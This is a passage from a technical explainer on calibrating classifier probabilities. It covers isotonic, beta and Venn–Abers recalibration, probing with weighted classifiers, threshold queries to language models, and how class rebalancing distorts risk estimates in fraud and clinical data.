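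Centred isotonic regression, a later variant, places each block's frequency at the block's average score and joins these points with straight lines, which removes nearly all the ties. In *CalArena*, a benchmark of recalibration methods, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) found that this variant generally worked better than the staircase on tabular data.

### Beta calibration and Venn–Abers predictors

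Some classifiers already give scores between 0 and 1 that are too extreme. Platt's sigmoid then has the wrong shape, since it spreads such scores out when they need pulling in. Beta calibration handles both cases. For a score s between 0 and 1 it fits

p = 1 / (1 + exp( −a ln s + b ln(1 − s) − c )),

which follows from assuming that the scores in each class have a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. An SVM's distances must first be squeezed into that interval. With a and b at zero or above, the map never decreases. With a = b = 1 and c = 0 it returns every score unchanged, so beta calibration can leave a well-calibrated classifier alone. It guarantees nothing if the true distortion lies outside the family.

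Silva Filho and colleagues warn that logistic calibration distorts probabilities that were already correct. This happens when the sigmoid takes the probability itself as its input, as it does in the popular software library scikit-learn. The distortion can be large for rare events. If a classifier gives correct probabilities of 0.1%, 1% and 10%, a sigmoid that leaves 0.1% and 10% unchanged turns the 1% into 0.15%. Using the log odds of the probability as the input avoids the problem, and is the same as beta calibration with a = b.

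Venn–Abers predictors build on isotonic regression. To forecast a new case, the method adds it to the calibration data as a non-event, runs isotonic regression and reads off the case's probability, p₀. It then repeats the run with the new case as an event to get p₁. For a new case with a score of 0.5 in the list above, p₀ is 1/3 and p₁ is 1/2. Users who need one number can take

p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁),

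which here is 3/7, or 43%.

If the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, then whichever of p₀ and p₁ was computed with the true label is guaranteed to be calibrated. This holds for any classifier and any shape of distortion. The forecaster does not know beforehand which of the two that will be, and the guarantee does not cover the merged probability, but this matters little when p₀ and p₁ are close together. A wide gap, like the one between 33% and 50%, is a warning that the calibration data are sparse.

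### What the comparisons found, from 2005 to 2026

*Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005), the best-known comparison, tested Platt scaling and isotonic regression on ten kinds of classifier and eight binary classification datasets. Scores from SVMs and boosted trees were too far from 0 and 1, which gives an S-shaped reliability diagram that Platt's sigmoid fits well. Naive Bayes scores were too close to 0 and 1. Neural networks and bagged trees (averages of many decision trees) were already well calibrated. After recalibration, boosted trees, random forests and SVMs gave the best probabilities.

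As scikit-learn's *Probability calibration* explains, quoting the same two authors, averages of trees have difficulty predicting probabilities near 0 or 1, which is a weakness with rare events. When the correct probability is close to 0, a single tree can only err upwards, so averaging does not cancel the errors.

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana also varied the amount of calibration data. Platt scaling did better on small sets, and isotonic regression needed roughly 1,000 cases to match it. That figure became a rule of thumb, but it refers to all cases, and at a base rate of 1% only about ten of them would be events.

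In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) applied five recalibration methods to 21 classifiers, including SVMs. Venn–Abers predictors cut the logarithmic score by 14.2% on average, beta calibration by 13.7% and Platt scaling by 9.8%, while isotonic regression made it slightly worse. Platt scaling helped in only 49.8% of runs, compared with 67.1% for beta calibration. The strongest classifiers seldom improved. CatBoost, a modern form of boosted trees, generally had better logarithmic scores without recalibration.

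Part of that harm may come from setting cases aside for calibration, which leaves fewer for training, rather than from the maps themselves. Manokhin and Grønhaug point out that their design cannot separate the two effects. However, the average ROC area fell slightly after Platt scaling, which cannot change the ranking, so the smaller training set is the likely cause of that drop.

Berta and colleagues avoided this problem by recalibrating stored predictions in nearly 2,000 experiments, though none used SVMs. On binary tasks, the methods with the best Brier scores were beta calibration, Platt's sigmoid applied to log odds, and quadratic scaling, which adds a squared term to the sigmoid. Platt had rejected this quadratic form, which follows when the scores in the two classes are normally distributed with different variances. The benefit of recalibration depended on the classifier. Leaving the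 predictions unchanged beat about half of the recalibration methods with older classifiers for tabular data, but fewer than a fifth with image classifiers.

In these experiments, isotonic regression improved the Brier score on average but worsened the logarithmic score. On the largest set of yes-or-no tasks, the logarithmic score worsened by 0.16, with a margin of error about as large. Methods that sort forecasts into bins looked best by ECE but poor by Brier score. On that same set of tasks, one of them reduced ECE the most but had the worst Brier score of all 20 entries, worse than even the uncorrected classifiers.

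The benchmarks gave different results for Venn–Abers predictors, which barely improved on the uncorrected classifiers in *CalArena*'s tabular tasks. The most likely reason is that Manokhin and Grønhaug included some classifiers, such as naive Bayes, whose logarithmic scores tended to be worse than those of a constant forecast and which therefore had a lot of room to improve.

Published gains from recalibration are also worth checking against the definitions of the scores. In *A Deep Learning Approach to Operational Flare Forecasting*, Abduallah and Wang (2024) applied isotonic regression to a neural network that predicts solar flares. For forecasts of the strongest flares a day ahead, they report that the Brier score fell from 0.263 to 0.226 and the skill score rose from 0.504 to 0.584. These numbers cannot all be right, because always forecasting the base rate b gives a Brier score of b(1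 − b), which is never above 0.25, so a skill score of 0.584 requires a Brier score of 0.104 or less.

### With only tens of events

Every method leaves the overall level of the probabilities uncertain. For ten events in 1,000 cases, the score interval used for Finley's forecasts runs from 0.54% to 1.83%, so every probability on the curve could be wrong by a factor of nearly two even if the curve's shape is right.

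Isotonic regression is least reliable when the calibration set contains few events. It fits a step function, and each step above 0% needs at least one event, so ten events allow at most ten different probabilities above 0%. Every score below that of the lowest-scoring event gets a forecast of exactly 0%. A future event is as likely as any of the ten in the calibration set to have the lowest score of the eleven, so about one future event in eleven will occur after a forecast of 0%. With 30 events in the calibration set, the share is still one in 31. The logarithmic penalty for such a forecast is infinite, and a user who trusted it would have had no protection.

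Venn–Abers predictors move isotonic regression's extreme probabilities away from 0 and 1. If 500 non-events score below the lowest-scoring event, a new case scoring below all of them has p₀ = 0 and p₁ = 1/501, and the merged probability is 1/502, or 0.2%. This equals Platt's smoothed target for 500 non-events. Between the extremes, the probability still changes in steps, as it does with isotonic regression.

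Platt scaling fits its two parameters to all the cases at once, and its smoothed targets keep the slope finite, which makes it the safest of these methods for a few dozen events. However, its probabilities at the highest scores depend on the assumption of a straight line, and that is where a forecaster of rare events most needs to be right and has the fewest cases to check. A third parameter could bend the line, but a few dozen events are hardly enough to estimate it. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025), an earlier paper from the *CalArena* team, grouped 104 datasets by the number of calibration cases. Curves with one, two and three parameters did about equally well when there were few cases, and the three-parameter curve did better only when there were more.

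### What no map can repair

All these methods use only the score. Suppose that half of the days with a score of 0.4 have a true event probability of 1% and the other half have 19%, perhaps because the SVM gives too little weight to humidity. The event occurs on 10% of these days overall, so a good map turns 0.4 into 10%. That forecast is perfectly calibrated, but it is too high for the first half of the days and too low for the second.

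The harm from merging such cases is called the grouping loss. For the Brier score, it is the average squared difference between each case's true probability and the average true probability of all cases with the same score, here 0.09² = 0.0081. The expected Brier score on these days is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Of this, 0.0081 is grouping loss, and the other 0.0819 would remain even if the forecaster knew each day's true probability. A user with a cost–loss ratio of 5% acts on all of these days and spends 0.05 of a loss per day. If the user knew each day's true probability, they would act on only half of the days and accept a 1% risk on the rest, which would lower the average expense, including expected losses, to 0.03 of a loss per day.

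A reliability diagram cannot show the problem, because the point for these days lies on the diagonal. Recalibration cannot solve it either, because it cannot add resolution. Berta and colleagues note that recalibration can even make the problem worse by merging different scores, as isotonic regression does within each of its blocks.

Reducing the grouping loss requires information beyond the score. Before Platt, Vladimir Vapnik, one of the inventors of the SVM, had proposed a method in which the probability depended on a case's position along the boundary as well as its distance from the boundary. Platt describes the method's results as strong, but it required solving a system of equations for every new forecast. He instead used a two-parameter curve that depended only on the score. Retraining the classifier at several costs is another way to recover some of the missing information, since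 each retraining can produce a different boundary.

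## Classifiers that only answer yes or no: learning a probability from many answers

Retraining at several costs also works for a classifier that has no score, because the best decision at each cost–loss ratio limits what the event's probability can be. A user with a ratio of 2% should act only if the probability is above 2%. So if the best decision for a case is to act at a ratio of 2% but not at 5%, the probability must lie between 2% and 5%.

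Training can impose any threshold t by penalizing each miss by 1 − t and each false alarm by t. For a case with true probability p, the average penalty for answering yes minus the average penalty for answering no is then t − p, so yes has the lower average penalty exactly when p is above t.

### Probing

*Estimating Class Membership Probabilities using Classifier Learners* (Langford and Zadrozny, 2005) describes probing, a method that estimates a probability from the answers of many yes-or-no classifiers. The forecaster chooses a set of thresholds and trains one classifier for each. For threshold t, every event in the training data has weight 1 − t and every non-event has weight t, and training minimises the total weight of the errors. At a threshold of 2%, an event weighs 49 times as much as a non-event. For a new case, the forecaster collects all the answers and sorts them so that the yeses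 come at the lowest thresholds. The estimated probability is the threshold where the answers change from yes to no.

Tasche (2021), in *Calibrating sufficiently*, writes the result as an average. If h(t) is 1 when the classifier for threshold t says yes and 0 when it says no, the estimate is

p̂ = ∫₀¹ h(t) dt.

With perfect answers, h(t) is 1 from 0 up to p and 0 from there on, so the integral equals p.

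Some learning algorithms do not accept weights. For these, Halck's *Using Hard Classifiers to Estimate Conditional Class Probabilities* changes some of the training labels at random, so that an unmodified classifier learns to answer yes where the event's probability is above a chosen threshold. This suits common events better than rare ones. Relabeling 49% of the non-events as events moves an ordinary classifier's threshold from 50% to 2%. In 1,000 days with 20 events, that would add about 480 false events to the 20 real ones.

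### How wrong answers affect the probability

The regret of a classifier is the amount by which its average cost exceeds the lowest cost that any classifier could reach with the same inputs. Langford and Zadrozny proved that low regret guarantees accurate probabilities. In Tasche's slightly tighter version,

E[(p̂ − p)²] ≤ 2 ∫₀¹ regret(t) dt.

A wrong answer at threshold t adds |t − p| to the loss of the right answer. If p̂ is too high by d, the classifiers must have wrongly answered yes over thresholds above p with a total length of at least d. The excess loss is smallest when these thresholds run from p to p + d, and it is then the area of a triangle, d²/2. The same argument applies when p̂ is too low, so the squared error is at most twice the total excess loss.

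The bound uses the average regret over all thresholds, so a few badly trained classifiers have a limited effect. Regret compares the classifiers' decisions with the best possible given the inputs, not with perfect decisions, so the bound is still meaningful when the inputs are poor predictors of the outcome. The project page *Machine Learning Reductions* lists probing as the first example of a "regret reduction", a proof that solving one learning problem nearly optimally also solves another nearly optimally.

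The guarantee is weaker for rare events because a small regret still allows an error as large as the base rate. Suppose the true probability is 2% every day and every classifier always answers no. Their average cost over all thresholds is 0.0100, which is within about 2% of the lowest possible cost, 0.0098, yet probing returns a probability of 0%. The bound still holds, since twice the regret is 0.0004, which allows a typical error of two percentage points.

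### Weighted support vector machines

Zeng and Zhang (2022), in *Linear Algorithms for Robust and Scalable Nonparametric Multiclass Probability Estimation*, describe a version for SVMs that Wang, Shen and Liu introduced in 2008. For each threshold t, training looks for the function f that minimises

(1/n) [ (1 − t) Σ max(0, 1 − f(xᵢ)) + t Σ max(0, 1 + f(xᵢ)) ] + λJ(f),

where the left sum runs over the events and the right sum over the non-events. The two max terms are the SVM's usual penalties for cases inside the strip or on the wrong side of it. J(f) measures how complicated the boundary is, and λ sets how much that matters. At t = 1/2 this is an ordinary SVM. With unlimited data and a flexible enough boundary, f is positive exactly where p is above t. The estimated probability is the midpoint between the highest threshold with a yes and the next one up. It converges to the true probability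 as the data grow, the gaps between thresholds shrink and λ goes to zero.

Wu, Zhang and Liu extended the method to three or more classes in 2010, but the computing time grew exponentially with the number of classes. Wang, Zhang and Wu proposed a faster variant in 2019. Zeng and Zhang report that this variant could outperform random forests, classification trees and a form of logistic regression.

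Nalbantov and Ivanov (2019), in *A Note on Posterior Probability Estimation for Classifiers*, change the class weights until the decision on one particular case flips, instead of using a fixed set of thresholds. They then calculate the probability from the weights at that point. If a case flips from no to yes when events weigh 30 times as much as non-events, the odds of the event are 1 to 30 and its probability is 1/31, or 3.2%. Nalbantov and Ivanov keep the total weight of the data constant, because otherwise the balance between the errors and the SVM's penalty on complexity would shift too.

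### Five thresholds and two days

Here are the answers of five classifiers on two days. The second column gives the training weight of an event relative to a non-event, (1 − t)/t.

| Threshold | Weight of an event | Monday | Tuesday | Tuesday, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 199 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1% | 99 | yes | no | yes |
| 2% | 49 | yes | yes | no |
| 5% | 19 | no | no | no |
| 10% | 9 | no | no | no |

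Monday's answers put the probability between 2% and 5%, with a midpoint of 3.5%. Tuesday's answers contradict each other, because the no at 1% implies a probability below 1% and the yes at 2% implies one above 2%. This can happen because two separately trained boundaries can cross, even if both are straight lines. Zeng and Zhang state that f never increases at a given point as the threshold rises, which would rule out such contradictions, but Nalbantov and Ivanov point out that nothing guarantees this in a finite sample.

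Sorting Tuesday's answers gives a probability between 1% and 2%, with a midpoint of 1.5%. Tasche's average gives a different number when the thresholds are unevenly spaced, because it weights each answer by the width of the range it covers. If each range ends halfway to the neighbouring threshold, the yes at 0.5% covers 0 to 0.75% and the yes at 2% covers 1.5% to 3.5%. The widths of these two ranges add up to 2.75%. The regret bound applies to this number, not to the 1.5% midpoint.

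Nalbantov and Ivanov suggest either smoothing the estimates with isotonic regression or treating the conflicting ones as lower and upper bounds. Neither method can identify which classifier was wrong. If the 2% classifier was wrong, the probability is between 0.5% and 1%, and if the 1% classifier was wrong, it is between 2% and 5%. The bounds seem preferable here because they show that a user with a cost–loss ratio of 7% need not act on Tuesday, but that the classifiers can't settle whether a user with a ratio of 1.5% should.

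Midpoints also fail at the top of the scale. A day with five yeses has a probability between 10% and 100%, and the midpoint of 55% is far too high for most rare events. A better estimate is how often the event followed five yeses in separate data, as with Finley's forecasts.

### Where to put the thresholds

Evenly spaced thresholds suit events that happen about half the time. Nalbantov and Ivanov tested their method on an artificial dataset with 1,000 cases of each class, using thresholds from 5% to 95% in steps of five percentage points. For an event with a base rate of 2%, most days would fall below the lowest threshold and get the same forecast of 2.5%, whether their true probability was 0.1% or 4%. The 18 classifiers with higher thresholds would nearly always output no.

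Separating 0.1% from 0.2% with evenly spaced thresholds would take 999 classifiers. If each threshold is double the last, ten classifiers cover the range from 0.1% to 51.2%, and each probability in that range is known to within a factor of two. This spacing also suits users, because the difference between 1% and 2% changes far more decisions about rare events than the difference between 51% and 52%.

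Low thresholds are hard to learn, however. At a threshold of 0.5%, each event counts as much as 199 non-events, so one unusual event can move the boundary a long way. The classifier must also find groups of days on which the event is rarer than one in 200. Being 95% confident of that for a single group takes about 600 days without an event. With less data, extra low thresholds mostly add contradictory answers.

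### Why probing can lose less than mapping one score

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) shows that, for any proper scoring rule, recalibration cannot reduce grouping loss, the harm from giving cases with different true probabilities the same forecast. Tasche argues that probing can reduce grouping loss. With a single linear SVM score, the boundary where the forecast is 1% is parallel to the boundary where it is 10%. Probing fits each boundary separately, so humidity can matter a lot for separating 0.5% from 2% and hardly at all for separating 5% from 20%. In the earlier example, days with a score of 0.4 had a true probability of either 1% or 19%. A classifier trained at a threshold of 5% lowers its training loss by separating them, if its inputs allow it to.

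Mapping a single score to a probability loses no information if the score ranks all cases in the order of their true probabilities. Tasche doubts that this is easy to achieve when there are many inputs. He gives an example with two correlated inputs and an event that occurs in 10% of cases. A naive Bayes score ignores the correlation, and even after perfect recalibration it leads to higher losses for users than the true probability does.

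The classifiers can be of different types, such as a decision tree at the 1% threshold and an SVM at 10%. Tasche also shows how to combine two existing probability forecasts. If one has the lower loss at every threshold below some point z and the other has the lower loss at every threshold above it, the forecaster can use each where it is better, and the Brier score of the combination is no worse than that of either forecast.

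These results assume unlimited data. With 20 events, each boundary has its own random errors, and Platt scaling may do better because it estimates only two parameters. Probing is most attractive when the classifier has no score to map, or when there are at least a few hundred events.

### Language models that return only an answer

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each possible next token it computes a number called a logit, and a higher logit makes that token more likely. If the model has to answer yes or no, the two logits define a hidden score,

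S = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_yes − z_no))),

which is the probability that the model answers yes. Many commercial interfaces hide the logits and return only the text. Outside users cannot retrain such a model at different costs, so they need other ways to get a probability.

The simplest way to get a probability from a model is to ask for one. Yoon, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *CLSGen*, using hospital discharge notes to predict whether a patient would die within 30 days. Their prompt asked for a whole number from 0 to 100, so the model could not give a probability between 0% and 1%. They cite several studies that found stated probabilities to be systematically overconfident. They also asked for a yes-or-no label ten times and took the majority, which takes ten times as many queries and still gives only a yes or no.

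Yoon and colleagues added an output layer to the model and trained it on labelled notes, while also training the model to keep explaining its answers. Their models classified better than the prompting methods. But this approach requires access to the model's weights, and their main measure was the area under the ROC curve, which does not test calibration.

Repeated sampling works without such access. With the sampling temperature set to 1, the model answers yes with probability S on each call, so the share of yes answers over many calls estimates S.

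### One threshold query per example

Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, use a setting called logit_bias, which lets the user add a constant to the logit of a chosen token. To ask whether S is at least t, they add

−ln( t / (1 − t) )

to the logit of yes and make the model pick the token with the higher logit. For t = 2% the constant is 3.89. The model then answers yes exactly when its hidden score is 2% or more. They also add 50 to both answer tokens, so that the model outputs nothing else. In 4,000 test queries the answer matched the hidden score every time.

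Each case gets only one query, so the method does not recover any individual score. It estimates properties of the whole set of forecasts once the outcomes are known. For the Brier score, each case gets a random threshold t between 0 and 1. The penalty is 2(1 − t) if the event happened and the answer was no, 2t if it did not happen and the answer was yes, and zero otherwise. The average penalty over t equals the squared error of the hidden score, for the same reason that the Brier score is an average over users with different cost–loss ratios. The random thresholds add some noise. For 1,000 cases of a 2% event, all with a hidden score of 2%, they raise the standard error of the Brier score from 0.0043 to 0.0050.

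The noise is much worse for the logarithmic score. If an event happens after a hidden score of 1%, the penalty is 4.6, but an estimate from a single evenly drawn threshold has a standard deviation of about 9. Plaud and colleagues therefore recommend drawing more thresholds near 0 and 1. For one model, this cut the typical error in the logarithmic score from about 1.15 to 0.26.

To estimate calibration error, they divide the examples into groups and give each group one bin boundary as its threshold. Suppose the classifier answers yes for 30% of the group with the 10% threshold and 22% of the group with the 20% threshold. Then about 8% of all examples have scores between 10% and 20%. The same subtraction, applied to the examples that got a yes and were events, gives the share of all examples that are events in that bin. If that share is 2%, the event happened in a quarter of the bin's cases,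 well above the bin's midpoint of 15%. Adding up such gaps over the bins gives an estimate of the ECE.

Estimates from different groups are noisy, so the method needs far more data than one that uses the scores. Plaud and colleagues derive convergence rates under which halving the typical error takes 32 times as many examples, compared with eight times when the scores are available. The method's bins also have equal widths, so most forecasts of a rare event would fall into the lowest one.

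They tested the method on four small open models whose hidden scores they could read. One dataset was BoolQ, with 3,270 yes-or-no questions. The other was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions that they turned into 56,168 true-or-false statements. After the 4,000 real queries, they simulated the answers from the stored scores to save computing time. In this table, the second column is the ECE calculated from the hidden scores, and the others give the typical error of each method in estimating it:

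| Model and dataset | ECE | Stated confidence | 1 sample | One threshold query | Binary search, 4 queries | 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, BoolQ | 0.218 | 0.115 | 0.110 | 0.025 | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| Gemma 2 9B, MMLU | 0.131 | 0.110 | 0.164 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.021 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BoolQ | 0.114 | 0.208 | 0.305 | 0.018 | 0.035 | 0.044 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 0.060 | 0.404 | 0.371 | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.014 |
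| Mistral 7B, BoolQ | 0.265 | 0.089 | 0.201 | 0.011 | 0.009 | 0.011 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 0.145 | 0.298 | 0.274 | 0.001 | 0.021 | 0.037 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, BoolQ | 0.346 | 0.143 | 0.030 | 0.057 | <0.001 | 0.002 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 0.194 | 0.018 | 0.050 | 0.021 | 0.001 | 0.004 |

With one call per example, the threshold query was the most accurate in six of the eight rows. Both exceptions involve Qwen, whose scores are so near 0 or 1 that a single sample comes close to them. Stated confidence also takes one call, but its estimate of the calibration error was off by at least 0.1 in six rows. None of these tests involved a rare event, since a quarter of the MMLU statements are true.

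The same single queries can also fit a recalibration map. Plaud and colleagues used temperature scaling, which multiplies the log odds of every score by one constant. Fitted on 1,024 questions, it achieved on average over 98% of the improvement possible with full access to the scores. Temperature scaling is a poor choice for rare events because it leaves a score of 50% at 50%, so it cannot correct a model that answers yes too often overall. The paper's proof also covers other smooth increasing maps, including a version of Platt's sigmoid that can raise or lower scores overall.

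This method requires an interface that offers logit_bias, lets the user turn off random sampling and allows single-token answers. Plaud and colleagues acknowledge that not every provider offers this. Forcing a one-token answer also prevents the model from reasoning in text first, and the lack of reasoning may make its answers worse.

### Telling 1% from 2%

A user who needs a probability for one new case has to query the classifier several times, and binary search does this efficiently. With the five thresholds from the earlier example, a query at 2% leaves three possible ranges, and at most two more queries find the right one. The answers can't contradict each other, because they all come from one fixed score. The binary search that Plaud and colleagues tested starts with log odds between −15 and 15 and halves the range with each query, so eight queries determine a small probability to within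 about 12%.

Sampling is far slower. If the hidden score is 1%, ten samples contain no yes 90% of the time, and if it is 2%, they contain none 82% of the time. Ten samples therefore say almost nothing about which it is. For n samples, the expected number of yeses is 0.01n or 0.02n, with standard deviations of √(0.0099n) and √(0.0196n). To keep the chance of confusing the two at about 5% either way, the gap of 0.01n must be 1.645 times the sum of these standard deviations, which gives

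n = ( 1.645 × (0.0995 + 0.14) / 0.01 )² ≈ 1,550.

That is roughly 1,550 calls for a single case.

The hidden score describes how the model picks its next word, so even a perfect measurement of it does not give the probability of the event. Suppose a model has correctly learnt that 2% of patients like this one die within 30 days. The most accurate answer to whether this patient will die is always no, so the share of yeses could be 0%. The score also depends on details unrelated to the event. When Plaud and colleagues swapped the letters A and B that stood for true and false, Mistral's probability for the same answer moved by 23 percentage points on average, and Gemma's by 4. They randomised the letters to cancel the preference for one letter across the dataset, but it still distorts individual scores.

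More samples bring the share of yeses closer to the hidden score, which can still differ from the frequency of the event. On BoolQ, eight samples per question were enough to estimate Qwen's calibration error almost exactly, but the error was still 0.346. To correct it, the forecaster has to group past cases by their hidden score and count how many were events, as with any other classifier. Telling whether the event follows 1% or 2% of the cases in a group again takes about 1,550 cases, and this time each one needs a known outcome.

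## Fraud and medical data: what rebalancing does to probabilities

Probing puts extra weight on events to move a classifier's threshold. Many developers use the same weights, or alter the training data to similar effect, only because the event is rare, and then read the model's outputs as probabilities. One widely used dataset holds 284,807 card payments from two days in September 2013, of which 492 (0.17%) were fraudulent, according to OpenML, a public library of datasets. Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi explain that algorithms that maximise accuracy tend to classify every payment in such data as legitimate. Rebalancing gives the frauds more influence on training.

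### Four ways to rebalance

Undersampling drops non-events at random. Fully balancing the card data this way would leave 984 payments, half of them frauds. Oversampling keeps all the data and repeats the events, so each fraud would appear about 578 times. Climate researchers also use undersampling when they train models to forecast heatwaves.

SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique of 2002, invents new events instead of repeating old ones. It takes an event xᵢ, picks one of the five events most similar to it, xⱼ, and places a new event at a random point on the line between them:

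x_new = xᵢ + λ(xⱼ − xᵢ), with λ drawn evenly between 0 and 1.

If SMOTE combines frauds of €100 and €300 with a λ of 0.25, the synthetic fraud is €150, and every other input also moves a quarter of the way from the first fraud to the second. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, counted 34,416 works that cite the original SMOTE paper.

Class weighting keeps the data unchanged and multiplies the penalty for errors on events by a factor w. A tutorial from TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, uses this method on the same card payments. The solar flare model Deep Flare Net also uses class weights.

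### The odds correction

Consider all cases with the same inputs, and let p be the share of them that are events. If the developer keeps every event but only a random fraction b of the non-events, the training data contain events and non-events in the ratio p to b(1 − p). A model that learns these frequencies correctly outputs a probability pₛ with

pₛ / (1 − pₛ) = (1/b) × p / (1 − p).

The true odds are therefore b times the model's odds. If each event has weight w instead, the ratio is wp to 1 − p, so the true odds are the model's odds divided by w. Repeating every event w times has the same effect.

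This is the same correction as for moving Finley's forecasts to a region with fewer tornadoes, where it was doubtful because quiet days might look different. Random undersampling removes that doubt because the non-events it keeps are a representative sample of all non-events. Dal Pozzolo and three colleagues published the formula for undersampling in 2015, in the paper that OpenML asks users of the card data to cite.

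For an event with a base rate of 2%, balancing to 50% means keeping 20 of every 980 non-events, so b = 1/49. An output of 90% has odds of 9. Dividing by 49 gives 0.184, and 0.184 / 1.184 is 15.5%. Other outputs convert as follows:

| Output of the balanced model | True probability |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.23% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 15.5% |
| 98% | 50% |
| 99% | 67% |

A user with a cost–loss ratio of 10% who treated these outputs as true probabilities would pay for protection whenever the true probability exceeded 0.23%. Among the highest outputs in the table, a difference of one percentage point corresponds to a rise in the true probability from 50% to 67%.

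The correction leaves the area under the ROC curve unchanged, as Platt's curve does, but it needs no calibration data, only b or w. It removes only the distortion that the sampling caused, so a model that was overconfident for other reasons remains overconfident.

Developers who do have calibration data often use Platt scaling after undersampling. *Using Platt's Scaling for Calibration After Undersampling* describes the limitations of this practice and proposes a modified version. A sigmoid fitted to the log odds can reproduce the odds correction exactly, because the correction only adds the constant ln b to them. A sigmoid fitted to the probabilities distorts them here too. One that correctly maps 10% to 0.23% and 90% to 15.5% maps 99% to 23% instead of the correct 67%.

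### Clinical risk models

van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested rebalancing on logistic regression, which models the log odds as a weighted sum of the inputs. Their case study used 3,369 premenopausal women who had surgery for a tumour in or near an ovary. The tumour was malignant in 20% of them. The models estimated the risk of malignancy from the woman's age, the size of the tumour and the number of small growths on its inner wall. The team trained them on 2,695 women, with and without rebalancing, and tested them on the other 674.

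All versions ranked the women about equally well, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.79 to 0.80, but their calibration differed greatly. The team measured calibration with the calibration intercept, the constant that must be added to the forecasts' log odds to make the average forecast match the observed rate of cancer. It is negative when the forecasts are too high. The intercept was about 0.05 without rebalancing and between −1.32 and −1.50 with it, so the rebalanced models overstated the odds of cancer by a factor of roughly four. The training data had 4.2 benign tumours for every malignant one, so the odds correction predicts an intercept of −ln 4.2, or −1.44.

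The team also calculated net benefit, which counts hits and subtracts false alarms, weighted according to the user's threshold. At thresholds of 30% or more, the rebalanced models had a negative net benefit, so a hospital that used them to refer patients to specialist surgeons would have done better to refer nobody.

In simulations with event rates of 30%, 10% and 1%, the typical intercepts were at or below −0.7, −2.1 and −4.5. By the formula, full balancing should give −0.85, −2.2 and −4.6, so miscalibration worsens as events get rarer. Across 24 scenarios with 2,000 runs each, no form of rebalancing gave a higher median ROC area than the original data, and undersampling often lowered it. In the hardest scenario, undersampling left about 25 events and 25 non-events to fit a model with 24 inputs, and ordinary logistic regression often failed to converge.

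Re-estimating the intercept on the original data corrected the average forecast in nearly all the simulations. But SMOTE, and to a lesser extent oversampling, also made the forecasts too extreme, and shifting them all by one constant can't fix that.

In 2025, Carriero and colleagues extended the simulations to machine-learning algorithms. Intharah and colleagues report that models trained without rebalancing had equal or better calibration in every scenario than models trained with it, and that recalibration could not always correct the rebalanced models.

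Rebalancing had a similar effect on real patient data. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, with event rates from 1.9% to 34.9%. Balancing the training data to a 50% event rate lowered the ROC area by 0.002 to 0.01, depending on the method, and raised the Brier score by 0.029 to 0.080. For undiagnosed diabetes, which affected 4% of the people in one survey, undersampling left the ROC area of a boosted-tree model at 0.83 but raised its Brier score from 0.027 to 0.184. Forecasting 4% for everyone would score 0.038, so the Brier skill score fell from about +0.3 to −3.8.

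One of the ten comparisons is probably not a fair test. The model for cardiovascular death overstated the odds by a factor of 27 even on the original data, which suggests that its developers had already weighted the classes.

### Tree ensembles, where SMOTE and undersampling differ

Rebalancing does less harm to some models. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, trained random forests and boosted trees on five public datasets. The number of non-events per event ranged from 1.9 to 70. Each result is an average over ten repetitions of five-fold cross-validation:

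| Training | ECE | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.052 | 0.850 |
| Class weights | 0.058 | 0.861 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.867 |
| Oversampling | 0.064 | 0.863 |
| Undersampling | 0.186 | 0.839 |

Liu then varied the amount of SMOTE used with the boosted trees, from no synthetic events to full balance. The ECE rose at every step, from 0.082 through 0.084, 0.087 and 0.088 to 0.089. This supports the view that the synthetic events worsen calibration, but the increase is small, and most of the miscalibration was present without SMOTE.

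These effects seem far weaker than the odds formula predicts. The formula assumes that a model reproduces the frequencies in its training data, which Liu's random forests don't quite do. Each tree grows until every leaf contains a single class, and a leaf with one event gives a probability of 100% whether that event counts once or 70 times. Extra weight can still change where the tree splits the data, but it has less influence than in logistic regression or a neural network, where it multiplies the predicted odds by nearly its full value. Liu's advice to prefer class weights when calibration matters therefore shouldn't be applied to those models.

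Undersampling is different because it removes non-events from which the trees learn where the event does not happen. On the dataset with 70 non-events per event, it raised the ECE from 0.008 to 0.395. Only 34 of the 2,417 cases were events, so about 50 training cases remained. Liu attributes the error mainly to this tiny training set, because a random subsample of the same size gave an ECE of 0.397. But that subsample was also balanced, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of balancing from that of sample size. With little data, a model's forecasts move towards the event rate in its training set, which balancing had raised from 1.4% to 50%. Undersampling also harmed calibration on a larger dataset, where roughly 3,000 training cases remained and the ECE rose from 0.022 to 0.123.

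### Why the correction fails for SMOTE

Liu also applied the odds correction to boosted trees trained with SMOTE. The average ECE rose from 0.090 to 0.096, and on one dataset it rose from 0.035 to 0.082. Isotonic regression, fitted on separate data, cut the average to 0.026.

The correction assumes that rebalancing changes only the share of events. Undersampling and repetition meet this condition, but SMOTE also changes what the events look like. Suppose 20 events among 1,000 cases lie around the edge of a region that holds 100 non-events and no events. Repeating the events puts no copies inside the region. SMOTE places synthetic events on straight lines between neighbouring events, and some of these lines cross the region. If 96 of the 960 synthetic events land there, a model will learn a probability of 96/196, or 49%. Dividing the odds by 49 gives a probability of 1.9%, although the region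 held no real events. Outside the region there are fewer synthetic events than the correction assumes, so the corrected odds there are about 10% too low on average.

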